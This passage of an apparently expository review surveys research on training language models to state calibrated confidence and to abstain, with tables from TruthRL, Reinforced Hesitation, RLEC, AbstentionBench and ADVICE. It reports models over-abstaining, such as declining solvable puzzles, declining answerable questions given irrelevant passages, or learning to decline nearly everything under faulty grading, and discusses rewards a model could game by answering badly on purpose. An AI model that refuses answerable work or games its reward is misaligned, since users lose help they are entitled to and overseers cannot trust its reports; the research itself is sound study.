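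Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets. They measured faithfulness with a revised version of Eikema and colleagues' score, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, faithfulness | Qwen3-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
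| Reinforcement learning without the self-judgment | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

RLMF was the most faithful method for both models, and its scores were similar across all ten datasets, including mathematics, even though the training questions were all trivia. With a prompt designed to improve faithfulness, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. The reported improvement of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning comes from Qwen3-8B, which became slightly less faithful with standard reinforcement learning. For Llama, the improvement was 9%.

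It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the self-judgment. Z stays close to 1 unless the prediction is far off, as the example shows, so RLMF also nearly doubles the weight on faithfulness for the better responses, and the comparison in the table doesn't separate the two effects. The choice of questions mattered too. Liu and colleagues picked those on which the model had rated its own faithfulness highest or lowest. When they picked questions at random, Qwen's accuracy was 23% instead of 57%, which suggests that the training is fairly sensitive to how it is set up.

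For Llama, the Brier score between internal confidence and correctness was 0.26 with RLMF and 0.20 with standard reinforcement learning, so the more faithful model had less accurate internal confidence. For Qwen, RLMF also did better on this measure, with 0.19 against 0.26 for standard reinforcement learning.

In a final step, another language model rewrites the response, replacing the scores with hedges such as "probably" that suit the reader and the kind of text. Faithfulness stayed about the same, at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Human judges preferred these hedges to those of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in at least 95% of comparisons for naturalness, variety, helpfulness and fit. Because the rewriting is separate, a developer can change the style without repeating the reinforcement learning.

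### Rewarding a text by what a reader can predict

RLMF handles longer responses by scoring each sentence. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), by Neil Band and colleagues, instead has a reader use the model's passage to answer a related question, and bases the reward on how good the reader's forecast is.

Suppose the model writes a short biography, and a reader uses it to predict where the person was born. If the model writes "probably in Lyon", the reader might give Lyon a probability of 0.7 and divide the rest among other cities. If it writes "in Lyon", the reader might give Lyon 0.98. The unhedged version helps the reader slightly more when it is right but hurts much more when it is wrong, so the model should hedge if it is unsure. Nobody has to define "probably" in advance, because the reader's forecasts determine what it means.

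Using people as readers during training would be far too slow, and using a large language model would be expensive, so Band and colleagues train a smaller network to stand in for the reader. It extracts the possible answers from the text and assigns each one a probability, with zero for any answer the text doesn't mention. A model could learn phrasings that suit this network but mislead real readers, so they penalize it for drifting too far from the supervised model they started with, and they base the evaluation on forecasts by people and by a simulated reader.

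The reward depends only on claims that bear on the question. If no training question covers the person's education, a false claim about it does not lower the reward, so the questions used in training determine which parts of a long text the model is trained to hedge.

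## Reinforcement learning that rewards abstaining

RLCR and similar methods train models to always answer, so the user has to decide whether to trust the answer. A developer who wants the model to make that decision can add a third outcome to the reward. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ. With λ = 0 this is ordinary RLVR, where guessing never scores lower than abstaining.

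If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, then:

expected reward for answering = p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

expected reward for abstaining = 0

Answering therefore earns a higher average reward than abstaining only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The table gives this threshold for three penalties, and the average reward for answering at three values of p.

| λ | Threshold | Answering at p = 0.6 | Answering at p = 0.8 | Answering at p = 0.95 |
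|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

This scheme uses the open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues as a training reward. A developer can also move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores a, the threshold is (1 + a)/2, so setting a to 0.5 gives the same threshold as setting λ to 3.

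The model attempts each question during reinforcement learning, so the reward depends on what it can do at that moment. Unlike R-Tuning, this method doesn't require sorting the questions into known and unknown beforehand, and it should avoid the outdated labels that Zhu and colleagues call dynamic conflict.

### One fixed penalty

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, set λ to 1. They train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for reasoning models, which samples a group of responses to each question and gives each response an advantage:

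advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that λ = 1 and that, of eight responses, four are right, two are wrong and two abstain. The mean reward is 0.25, so the abstentions, which earn 0, become less likely. If one is right, five are wrong and two abstain, the mean is −0.5 and the abstentions become more likely. With λ = 1, an abstention earns more than the mean exactly when fewer than half of the attempted answers are right, which matches the earlier threshold of 0.5.

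The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 web pages each, and a language model marked the answers. The table shows the percentages of questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got right, got wrong and declined when given retrieved documents. The average also covers Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions. R-Tuning here means replacing the answer with "I don't know" when the model failed all 256 attempts.

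| Method | CRAG | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allowing "I don't know" | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 / 33.1 / 18.5 | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, TruthRL reduced errors by an average of 28.9 percentage points and correct answers by 7.8, so only about a fifth of its extra abstentions replaced a correct answer. Correct answers fell more on MuSiQue, from 26.1% to 15.0%. Without documents, the model declined an average of 48.5% of questions, answered 31.0% correctly, and answered 20.5% incorrectly.

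Wei and colleagues rank methods by truthfulness, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. TruthRL is trained with this measure as its reward, so the ranking favours it somewhat. Even so, TruthRL scored below zero on MuSiQue with both Llama and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, with and without documents, so declining every question would have scored higher.

The same measure affects their conclusion that abstentions should earn exactly 0. On CRAG, raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 lowered the error rate from 19.4% to 15.8% but also lowered correct answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. Truthfulness fell from 37.2 to 34.7, and Wei and colleagues conclude that the higher reward encourages too much abstention. But for a user who loses three points for each error, the ranking reverses, as the threshold formula predicts, with scores of 3.1 for the 0.5 reward and −1.6 for the 0 reward.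 Penalizing each abstention by 0.5 raised correct answers by only about one percentage point and errors by 7.5.

This behavior carried over to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), which were absent from training. TruthRL answered 84.6% correctly and declined 2.7%, whereas the model tuned with R-Tuning declined 91.3%. Truthfulness improved less for the larger Qwen2.5 32B (10.9 points) than for the 3B and 7B versions (about 22 points). Wei and colleagues also tried giving a reward of 1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed 256 times. This lowered average truthfulness from 25.6 to 23.2, which they attribute to labels that don't change as the model learns.

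### A separate model for each penalty

A single λ suits only one kind of user. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, propose Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each λ. They first checked whether prompting would be enough by telling 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. On 1,273 medical exam questions, the models never abstained. On GPQA, some models did respond to the penalty. GPT-4o declined 4.9% of questions when the prompt mentioned no penalty and 20.8% when it set a penalty of 100. Kalai and colleagues later found a similar weakness in newer models.

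Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,994 problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They tested it on 2,538 others, with 16 responses to each. They also used the test problems to choose which training checkpoint to report, so the figures may slightly overstate performance.

| λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
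| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 is a good trade because it removes nearly half the errors and reduces correct answers by less than one point. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduces correct answers by 19 points and errors by 2.5 points. That is worthwhile only if avoiding one error is worth more than about eight correct answers.

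Other runs used Qwen3-1.7B and 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 0, the model solved about 84% and got most of the rest wrong. With λ = 1, it solved 77.5%, declined 19.5% and got about 3% wrong, and it declined far more of the hard puzzles than the easy ones. Models sometimes declined puzzles that they could solve. On some puzzles, the λ = 0 model was right in more than 85% of attempts, but the λ = 10 model declined every time. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions and found that 59% cited time or effort, as in "This is taking too long". The prompt told the model to abstain if it couldn't finish within 4,000 tokens, so it partly learned when to stop working.

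When a model abstains, the question can also be passed to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem to the λ = 10 model, passed it to the λ = 5 model if the first abstained, and so on down to λ = 0. This gave 90.0% correct answers with an average of 1.58 queries per problem, compared with 91.1% for a majority vote over 16 responses from the λ = 0 model. But the other 10.0% of answers were wrong, so most of the protection against errors was lost. Stopping before the λ = 0 model gave 88.5% correct and 6.9% wrong, about the same as using the λ = 1 model alone.

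An alternative is to have an RLCR model abstain whenever its stated confidence falls below the threshold. In theory, the two approaches make identical decisions if the confidence is accurate. On MATH, they were close at λ = 1, where the RLCR model got 87.3% right and 7.4% wrong. At λ = 10, it got only 42.7% right, compared with 62.9% for the specially trained model, with similar error rates. Part of that gap may come from rounding. Raising the threshold from 0.67 to 0.83 barely changed what the RLCR model answered, but raising it to 0.91 removed nearly half of its correct answers. This would happen if the model often stated its confidence as "0.9", just below the threshold.

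### How training gets stuck

With GRPO, a model learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses. If all eight responses abstain, all eight rewards are 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that always abstains will therefore keep abstaining. If no response abstains, training can make right answers more likely than wrong ones, but it can't reinforce abstaining. Both research teams told the model in the prompt that it may say "I don't know", which helps keep some abstentions in the sample.

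Wei and colleagues saw abstentions fall quickly to almost none under the right-or-wrong reward, which never rewards abstaining. An abstention scores the same as an error, so it falls below the average in any group that contains a right answer. When they checked whether their three-way reward worked as intended, they found that abstentions became more common in groups where the other responses were all wrong and less common in groups where at least one was right.

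Faulty grading can teach a model to abstain almost all the time. When Wei and colleagues graded answers with simple rules instead of a language model, the trained model declined about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. They attribute the failure to the rules not recognizing answers that are correct in substance. Such grading makes the model appear correct much less often than it is, and with λ = 1, a model that appears correct less than half the time should abstain.

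A very large penalty can also lead a model to abstain on everything. On the logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues' λ = 20 model ended up declining every puzzle. Their λ = 10 model declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but only about 10% by step 300, which they interpret as evidence that it was learning when to abstain. The early abstention probably came from unfinished responses. The untrained model ran past the length limit on about 90% of hard puzzles, and an unfinished or badly formatted response lost half of λ, or 10 points in the λ = 20 run, so abstaining was safer until the model learned to finish.

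The MATH runs began with 20 steps of ordinary RLVR to teach the model the answer format, and only then introduced the penalty. None of those runs ended in constant abstention, even with the largest penalty, 10. Right, wrong, declined and badly formatted responses were recorded separately throughout training, because the error rate also falls when a model stops answering.

### One model that takes the threshold as an instruction

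Keeping a separate model for each kind of user is expensive, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH, with the penalty λ drawn at random and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained at the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better than this one. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), had been even less successful at adapting to the prompt, and its error rates hardly changed with the stated threshold.

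*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure of ERT to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Let t be the accuracy the user asks for, and let the penalty for a wrong answer be t/(1 − t). Suppose six of eight responses are wrong and two abstain. The penalty is 1 when t is 0.5 and 9 when t is 0.9. After the division, the abstentions have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. Without the division, the abstentions have an advantage of 0.75 when t is 0.5 and 6.75 when t is 0.9.

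The penalty remains after the division only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He et al. counted such groups during training and found that they were rare and became rarer, while groups with a single outcome came to dominate. Doubling the group size to 16 did not fix ERT.

RLEC subtracts the group mean but does not divide. Because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, the strictest requests would then dominate training, so RLEC multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ. The factor is the same for every outcome, so the threshold stays at t. For t = 0.9, the rewards for right and wrong answers are 1 and −9 when b = 0, and 0.1 and −0.9 when b = 1. Training starts at b = 0, to give the model a strong signal about the requested accuracy, and moves steadily to b = 1 for stability.

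He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B base models on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions from which they had removed some of the evidence. The prompt asked for an answer only if the model was at least t confident, with t between 0 and 0.9. The table gives averages over eight test sets. Shortfall is how far accuracy on the answered questions falls below t, or zero if accuracy is at least t. The score gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Shortfall and score are also averaged over ten values of t from 0 to 0.9. For RLCR, a rule outside the model turned its stated confidence into abstentions.

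| Model and method | Accuracy when answering everything | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, RLVR | 47.1% | 0.151 | 0.072 |
| 4B, RLCR | 46.4% | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| 4B, RLEC | 46.6% | 0.114 | 0.153 |
| 30B, RLVR | 52.3% | 0.130 | 0.088 |
| 30B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.092 | 0.146 |
| 30B, RLEC | 52.4% | 0.083 | 0.188 |

RLEC kept the model's ability to answer and made its behaviour depend clearly on the request, with the 4B model's abstention rate rising from about 19% to 49% as t rose from 0.1 to 0.9. At 4B, RLEC met requests better than RLCR but had a lower score, while at 30B it did better on both measures. RLEC also allows finer control. In tests on AIME, a mathematics competition, its abstention rate rose steadily as t increased in steps of 0.01, whereas the RLCR model stated its confidence only in tenths.

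The models can fall short of the accuracy a user requests. At t = 0.9, the 4B model was right on only about 81% of the questions it answered. The 30B model did far worse on a cleaned version of SimpleQA, with an average shortfall of 0.37, which implies that only about 9% of its answers were right. It scored 8.3% when it had to answer everything, so abstaining avoided many errors but hardly made the remaining answers more reliable. The training questions were about reasoning and reading, and the skill did not transfer well to recalling obscure facts from memory.

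The evidence for the explanation is good but incomplete. When He and colleagues put the division back, the model behaved almost identically at every t, as they predicted. But Mohamadi and colleagues had already used a version of GRPO without the division, and their single model still responded only weakly. They may have stopped too early, since they trained for 150 steps, roughly a quarter as long as He and colleagues. One of RLEC's variants, with b fixed at 0.5, began to separate the requests only after about 400 steps.

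The gradual change in b also has less support than the rest of the method. At 4B, fixing b at 0 or 0.5 gave smaller shortfalls and higher scores than changing it gradually. He and colleagues prefer the gradual change because it kept accuracy about a point higher, but they trained each version only once, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

### Confidence rewards as a mix of thresholds

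RLCR's confidence reward is a weighted average of three-way abstention rewards over all thresholds. Tan and colleagues generalise this to any set of users with different thresholds, where each threshold has a weight. When the model states a confidence, users whose thresholds lie below it accept the answer, and the others treat it as an abstention. The weighted average of these users' three-way rewards is a reward for stated confidence.

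Suppose three equally important users have confidence thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. If the model states a confidence of 0.8, the first two users accept the answer. The model's reward is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67 if it is right and (−1 − 3 + 0)/3 = −1.33 if it is wrong. When its true chance of being right is 0.8, the average reward is 0.27. Overstating its confidence as 0.95 would lead the strictest user to accept the answer too and lower the average to −0.07, while understating it as 0.6 would leave only the first user accepting and lower the average to 0.20.

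Tan and colleagues wanted rewards that a model can't game by answering badly on purpose, so they asked for three properties. Higher stated confidence should never reduce the reward for a right answer or increase it for a wrong one. The reward should be a proper scoring rule. A model that reports its confidence honestly should never earn less on average for being more likely to be right.

They prove that a reward has all of these properties exactly when it meets two conditions. First, a small rise in stated confidence must change the rewards for right and wrong answers in the right proportion. At a confidence of 0.8, for example, it must add one unit to the reward for a right answer for every four it takes from the reward for a wrong one. Second, at the lowest possible confidence, a right answer must still earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR only just meets the second condition, since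 both earn 0. The doubled Brier penalty and the log reward fail it, and their models gave up on hard questions when trained with either.

Every mix of thresholds passes both tests, and every reward that passes is such a mix, possibly with a fixed amount added for each outcome, at least as large for a right answer as for a wrong one. Choosing a safe confidence reward therefore largely means deciding how much weight to give to lenient and strict users. RLCR gives more weight to lenient thresholds. The hybrid of the Brier and log scores weights all thresholds equally, so it penalizes overconfidence more. If the true chance of being right is 0.7, stating either 0.9 or 0.5 instead lowers RLCR's average reward by 0.04, while the hybrid's falls by 0.13 for 0.9 and 0.05 for 0.5.

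A model that can't judge its chances exactly should then tend to err in the direction that the reward penalizes less. Tan and colleagues tested this by training with eight safe rewards, ranging from plain correctness to the hybrid, on HotpotQA and mathematics problems. The models' confidence errors tended to follow the predicted order, with more overconfidence under the lenient rewards and more underconfidence under the strict ones. This order is relative, so a model trained with a strict reward isn't necessarily underconfident. Strict rewards can also make training harder. The hybrid, which did poorly on DeepMath, penalizes a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence by 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 for RLCR.

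## How far the results for text-only models hold up

Researchers who propose a training method usually also choose the questions that test it. Some outside checks come from researchers with competing methods, who retrain models with R-Tuning or ConfTuner to compare with their own. Others come from benchmarks that test models as their developers released them. These benchmarks show which kinds of question a method has to handle and how well ordinary training already handles them, but they can't show whether a particular method works.

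### Questions with something missing

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled a broad benchmark of this kind, *AbstentionBench*. They reviewed 82 datasets, kept 17 and built three more, which gave over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. They sorted the questions into six groups.

| Group | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | What did Homer eat on his tenth birthday? |
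| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who holds the marathon world record? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a point of view | Is it wrong to lie to a dying friend? |
| Underspecified context | A necessary detail is missing | How much of a drug should my dog get at 5 mg per kg? |
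| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means | How far away is Springfield? |

R-Tuning and its successors mainly train models for a different case, where the model has not learned a fact. In Kirichenko and colleagues' example about the dog, the model may know everything about the drug, but the question leaves out the dog's weight, so the model should ask for it.

Kirichenko and colleagues built three sets from mathematics and science problems in GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA by deleting the background before the final question. They also kept the original versions so they could detect needless abstentions. Their main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Recall ignores needless abstentions, but they report that most abstentions they saw were appropriate. Their scoring is also lenient, because a caveat or a partial answer counts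 as abstaining. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, matched human labels on 88% of a sample, which is not accurate enough to rank models with similar scores.

No model did well on every set of questions. Recall ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B had the best averages. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters hardly differed. More accurate models abstained better on the mathematics problems with missing background, but worse on questions whose answers had changed since training.

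Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell on mathematics and science too. Both models learned to reason from written examples, so RLVR didn't directly cause the drop. Tülu 3 provides better evidence about RLVR because its developers published a checkpoint after each stage of training. Supervised tuning and training on people's preferences mostly raised recall, and RLVR then lowered it. This matches what Wei and colleagues saw when they trained with a right-or-wrong reward. On questions with missing context, however, recall dropped sharply during supervised tuning, perhaps because the tuning data contained few such questions.

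Longer reasoning didn't help either. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved accuracy, but abstention stayed level on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and got worse on another. The model often invented the missing information and then solved the resulting problem.

Two results from Kirichenko and colleagues suggest a milder problem than the fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty that they conclude models have. The models often expressed doubt in their chains of reasoning but left it out of their final answers, and a system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution and still don't abstain. These models seem to recognise many unanswerable questions but lack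 the habit of saying so, which is a more hopeful diagnosis because training can change a habit. The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and none was trained with the three-way rewards of Wei and colleagues or Mohamadi and colleagues, which are meant to change this habit.

### Declining the right questions

A developer can raise recall just by making a model decline more questions. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures whether a model declines the questions it would get wrong, regardless of how many it declines in total. Its Refusal Index is the rank correlation, across questions, between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of answering it wrongly. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two chances are unrelated.

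Estimating those chances directly would take many samples per question, so Pan and colleagues run the test twice, first letting the model decline questions and then requiring it to answer the ones it declined. Kalai and colleagues' figures for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA give a rough example, if we assume its other answers stayed the same on the second run.

| Share of all questions | Wrong if made to answer | Right if made to answer |
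|---|---|---|
| Declined | 57.4% | 5.8% |
| Answered | 20.8% | 16.0% |

If GPT-5-mini had declined questions at random, the top left cell would hold 63.2% × 78.2% = 49.4%. The actual figure is higher, so the abstentions do favour questions it would get wrong. To turn the excess into a correlation, Pan and colleagues assume that a hidden, normally distributed score lies behind each of the two outcomes, and that the model declines, or errs, when the score passes a threshold. They find the correlation ρ between the two scores that best reproduces the four cells, and convert it:

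Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

For GPT-5-mini, ρ comes to about 0.64 and the index to about 0.62.

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025. On SimpleQA, they gave five of them four system prompts, ranging from permissive to cautious. The index varied much less across prompts than the shares of questions declined and answered correctly. Its standard deviation averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 39% for the share declined and 31% for the share correct, though for Gemma 3 12B it was 23%. Asking for caution therefore mostly leads a model to give fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, without making it better at choosing which questions to decline.

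The two Claude models, 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet 4, scored highest. Most Qwen models also did better than their accuracy would predict, while the Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models did worse. Accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index, and size was not strongly related to it. Pan and colleagues infer that a developer's data and training methods matter more than accuracy or size. That is plausible, but most families in the comparison had only one or two models.

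They also describe the index as stable and intrinsic to a model, which their results don't fully support. Across eight test settings, the agreement between its rankings was 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random rankings would score about 0.25. Rankings by accuracy or by the share of questions declined agreed much better, at 0.87 and 0.86. When the researchers remove the effects of those two factors, the index has the highest agreement, at 0.49, while the other measures drop to between 0.30 and 0.39.

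For five open models, the index averaged 0.48 on questions about Wikipedia facts. With documents in the prompt, it averaged 0.56 when a passage was misleading, 0.32 when half the questions had a passage that lacked the answer, and 0.24 when the passages contradicted each other.

### When a search finds nothing useful

Many systems search for documents before the model answers, so the prompt may contain a fact the model doesn't know. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to abstention when the search fails. The researchers first sampled each model's answers without documents to find out which questions it could usually answer from memory. Then they gave it ten passages, which were either all irrelevant or included one that contained the answer. They chose irrelevant passages that resembled the question, which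 made them hard to dismiss.

Qwen2.5 7B was retrained in several ways. R-Tuning used questions without passages. Two other versions added passages to the training prompts. In one, the passages were all irrelevant, and the target was the correct answer if the model knew it and "I don't know" otherwise. In the other, the passages were relevant and the target was always the correct answer. The first figure in the table is the share of responses that were either correct or an appropriate abstention, and the second is how often the model abstained on questions it could answer from memory.

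| Training | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.7% / 0% | 29.0% / 35.5% | 86.3% / 0% |
| R-Tuning | 45.7% / 10.5% | 45.7% / 67.8% | 83.0% / 6.6% |
| Irrelevant passages | 48.7% / 3.9% | 62.0% / 27.0% | 78.7% / 17.1% |
| Relevant passages | 44.3% / 0% | 40.0% / 0% | 82.7% / 0% |

Even without retraining, irrelevant passages led the model to decline over a third of the questions it could have answered. R-Tuning nearly doubled this over-abstention rate, to 67.8%. The model's overall score still rose, because it also declined many questions it could not have answered. Without documents, the R-Tuned model's over-abstention rate was 10.5%, so a developer who tested it only that way would have had no reason to expect the higher rate.

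Training with irrelevant passages helped most when the search failed but gave the worst result when it succeeded. Zhou and colleagues think the tuned models decline questions they couldn't answer from memory and overlook the passage that would have helped. This can't be the whole explanation, since the 17.1% are questions the model could also answer from memory. When one passage contained the answer, every form of retraining gave worse results than no retraining.

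Better abstention didn't bring better calibration either. When given ten irrelevant passages, the version trained on relevant passages never declined to answer, but its Brier score (0.204) was slightly better than that of the version that declined most sensibly (0.216).

Zhou and colleagues avoid part of the conflict by applying a rule outside the model. The system samples answers with and without the documents, compares how well they agree, and then either answers from memory, answers from the documents or abstains. With ten irrelevant passages, this raised the overall score of the version trained on such passages from 62.0% to 72.9% and cut over-abstention to 17.6%. The method requires many samples per question and thresholds fitted in advance, and they describe the all-irrelevant setting as idealised.

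### Whether stated confidence depends on the answer

A model's stated confidence should depend on the particular answer it accompanies. But in an example from Wang and Stengel-Eskin, a model replies 90% both when asked how confident it is that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and when asked the same about 1990. They call this suggestibility, a tendency to accept a claim because someone has stated it.

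Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested for the problem by swapping answers. For each TriviaQA question, they sampled up to 30 answers from the model. They put each answer after the question and recorded the probability the model gave each score on a confidence scale, such as 0 to 9. They then compared these distributions for every pair of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. For both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the values clustered near zero, with a long tail of larger ones. Results were similar on two multiple-choice sets, where they swapped the given options.

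A small divergence isn't always a fault. Two wrong guesses at a birthday should get the same low confidence, and the researchers chose pairs of answers that differed in content, regardless of which was right. A second check gives stronger evidence of a fault, because the models still stated high confidence when Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless padding.

Their remedy trains on pairs. They take TriviaQA questions that the model answers correctly and sample a wrong answer to each, which leaves about 1,000 to 2,000 pairs per model. Let c be the model's average confidence in the right answer, w its average confidence in the wrong one, and D the divergence between the two distributions. Then:

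loss = language loss + max(0, 0.6 − D) + max(0, 1 − (c − w)) + |1 − (c + w)|

The language loss preserves the model's ability to answer. The second term pushes the two distributions apart, the third favours higher confidence in the right answer (c) than in the wrong one (w), and the last keeps c and w adding up to 1. If c is 0.9 and w is 0.8, the last two terms are 0.9 and 0.7. If w falls to 0.1, they are 0.2 and 0. Unlike ConfTuner's loss, this isn't a proper scoring rule, because the third term keeps falling as the gap widens, until c is 100% and w is 0%. A model trained with it may be well calibrated in practice, but the loss doesn't guarantee that.

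The table gives ECE and then AUROC. Seo and colleagues trained ADVICE on TriviaQA only. LogiQA tests logical reasoning.

| Model and method | TriviaQA | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no tuning | 0.169 / 0.562 | 0.269 / 0.508 | 0.538 / 0.505 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ConfTuner | 0.052 / 0.663 | 0.139 / 0.582 | 0.286 / 0.544 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ADVICE | 0.104 / 0.770 | 0.086 / 0.692 | 0.230 / 0.579 |
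| Mistral 7B, no tuning | 0.328 / 0.516 | 0.353 / 0.515 | 0.518 / 0.521 |
| Mistral 7B, ConfTuner | 0.081 / 0.803 | 0.360 / 0.708 | 0.248 / 0.631 |
| Mistral 7B, ADVICE | 0.145 / 0.747 | 0.287 / 0.627 | 0.356 / 0.593 |
| Gemma 2 9B, no tuning | 0.219 / 0.527 | 0.210 / 0.501 | 0.391 / 0.509 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ConfTuner | 0.057 / 0.827 | 0.110 / 0.757 | 0.184 / 0.714 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ADVICE | 0.062 / 0.774 | 0.056 / 0.659 | 0.119 / 0.578 |

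ConfTuner improved AUROC in all nine cases and ECE in all but one, Mistral on MMLU. This is a good result for ConfTuner because it comes from researchers with a competing method. Calibration was still worse on questions unlike those used in training.

ADVICE also improved both measures in every case, with little change in accuracy. Seo and colleagues say it beat ConfTuner in 19 of 24 comparisons on MMLU and LogiQA, although the figures in their table give 16. The Llama comparison is also uneven, because they used the ConfTuner model its developers had published but trained the Mistral and Gemma versions on their own TriviaQA data. On Mistral and Gemma, ConfTuner had the higher AUROC on all three test sets. This fits poorly with the theory that confidence goes wrong mainly because models ignore their answers. If that were so, a method that forces models to take the answer into account should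 do best at separating right answers from wrong ones. ConfTuner doesn't explicitly train models to do this, but its labels depend on whether each answer was right, so it may teach the same thing indirectly.

After ADVICE training, stated confidence fell when padding replaced the answer, as intended. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) supports the diagnosis with evidence from inside the model, tracing inflated confidence to a small set of components that respond when the model has committed to an answer, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct.

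*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models also state higher confidence in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as though the user had written it reduced overconfidence without any training. This didn't remove the underlying cause, but it is an easy precaution for anyone who collects confidence scores from a chat model.

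The problem also appears in recent frontier models, at least on one unusual task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to identify an answer by its author's age. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so a score of 90% was a better clue to which model had given it than to whether the answer was correct. Few people can judge an author's age from a short text, so the models may have had little evidence to use. That would explain the lack of a relation, but a well-calibrated model would then have stated low confidence throughout.

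### Doubt that a model does not express

A model can respond honestly to an unfamiliar name by making a more general claim instead of abstaining. Someone who has only read that Allan Peiper is an Australian cyclist can safely say that he was born in Australia, but not that he was born in Victoria. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) call this a Gricean retreat, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as they can without asserting what they don't know.

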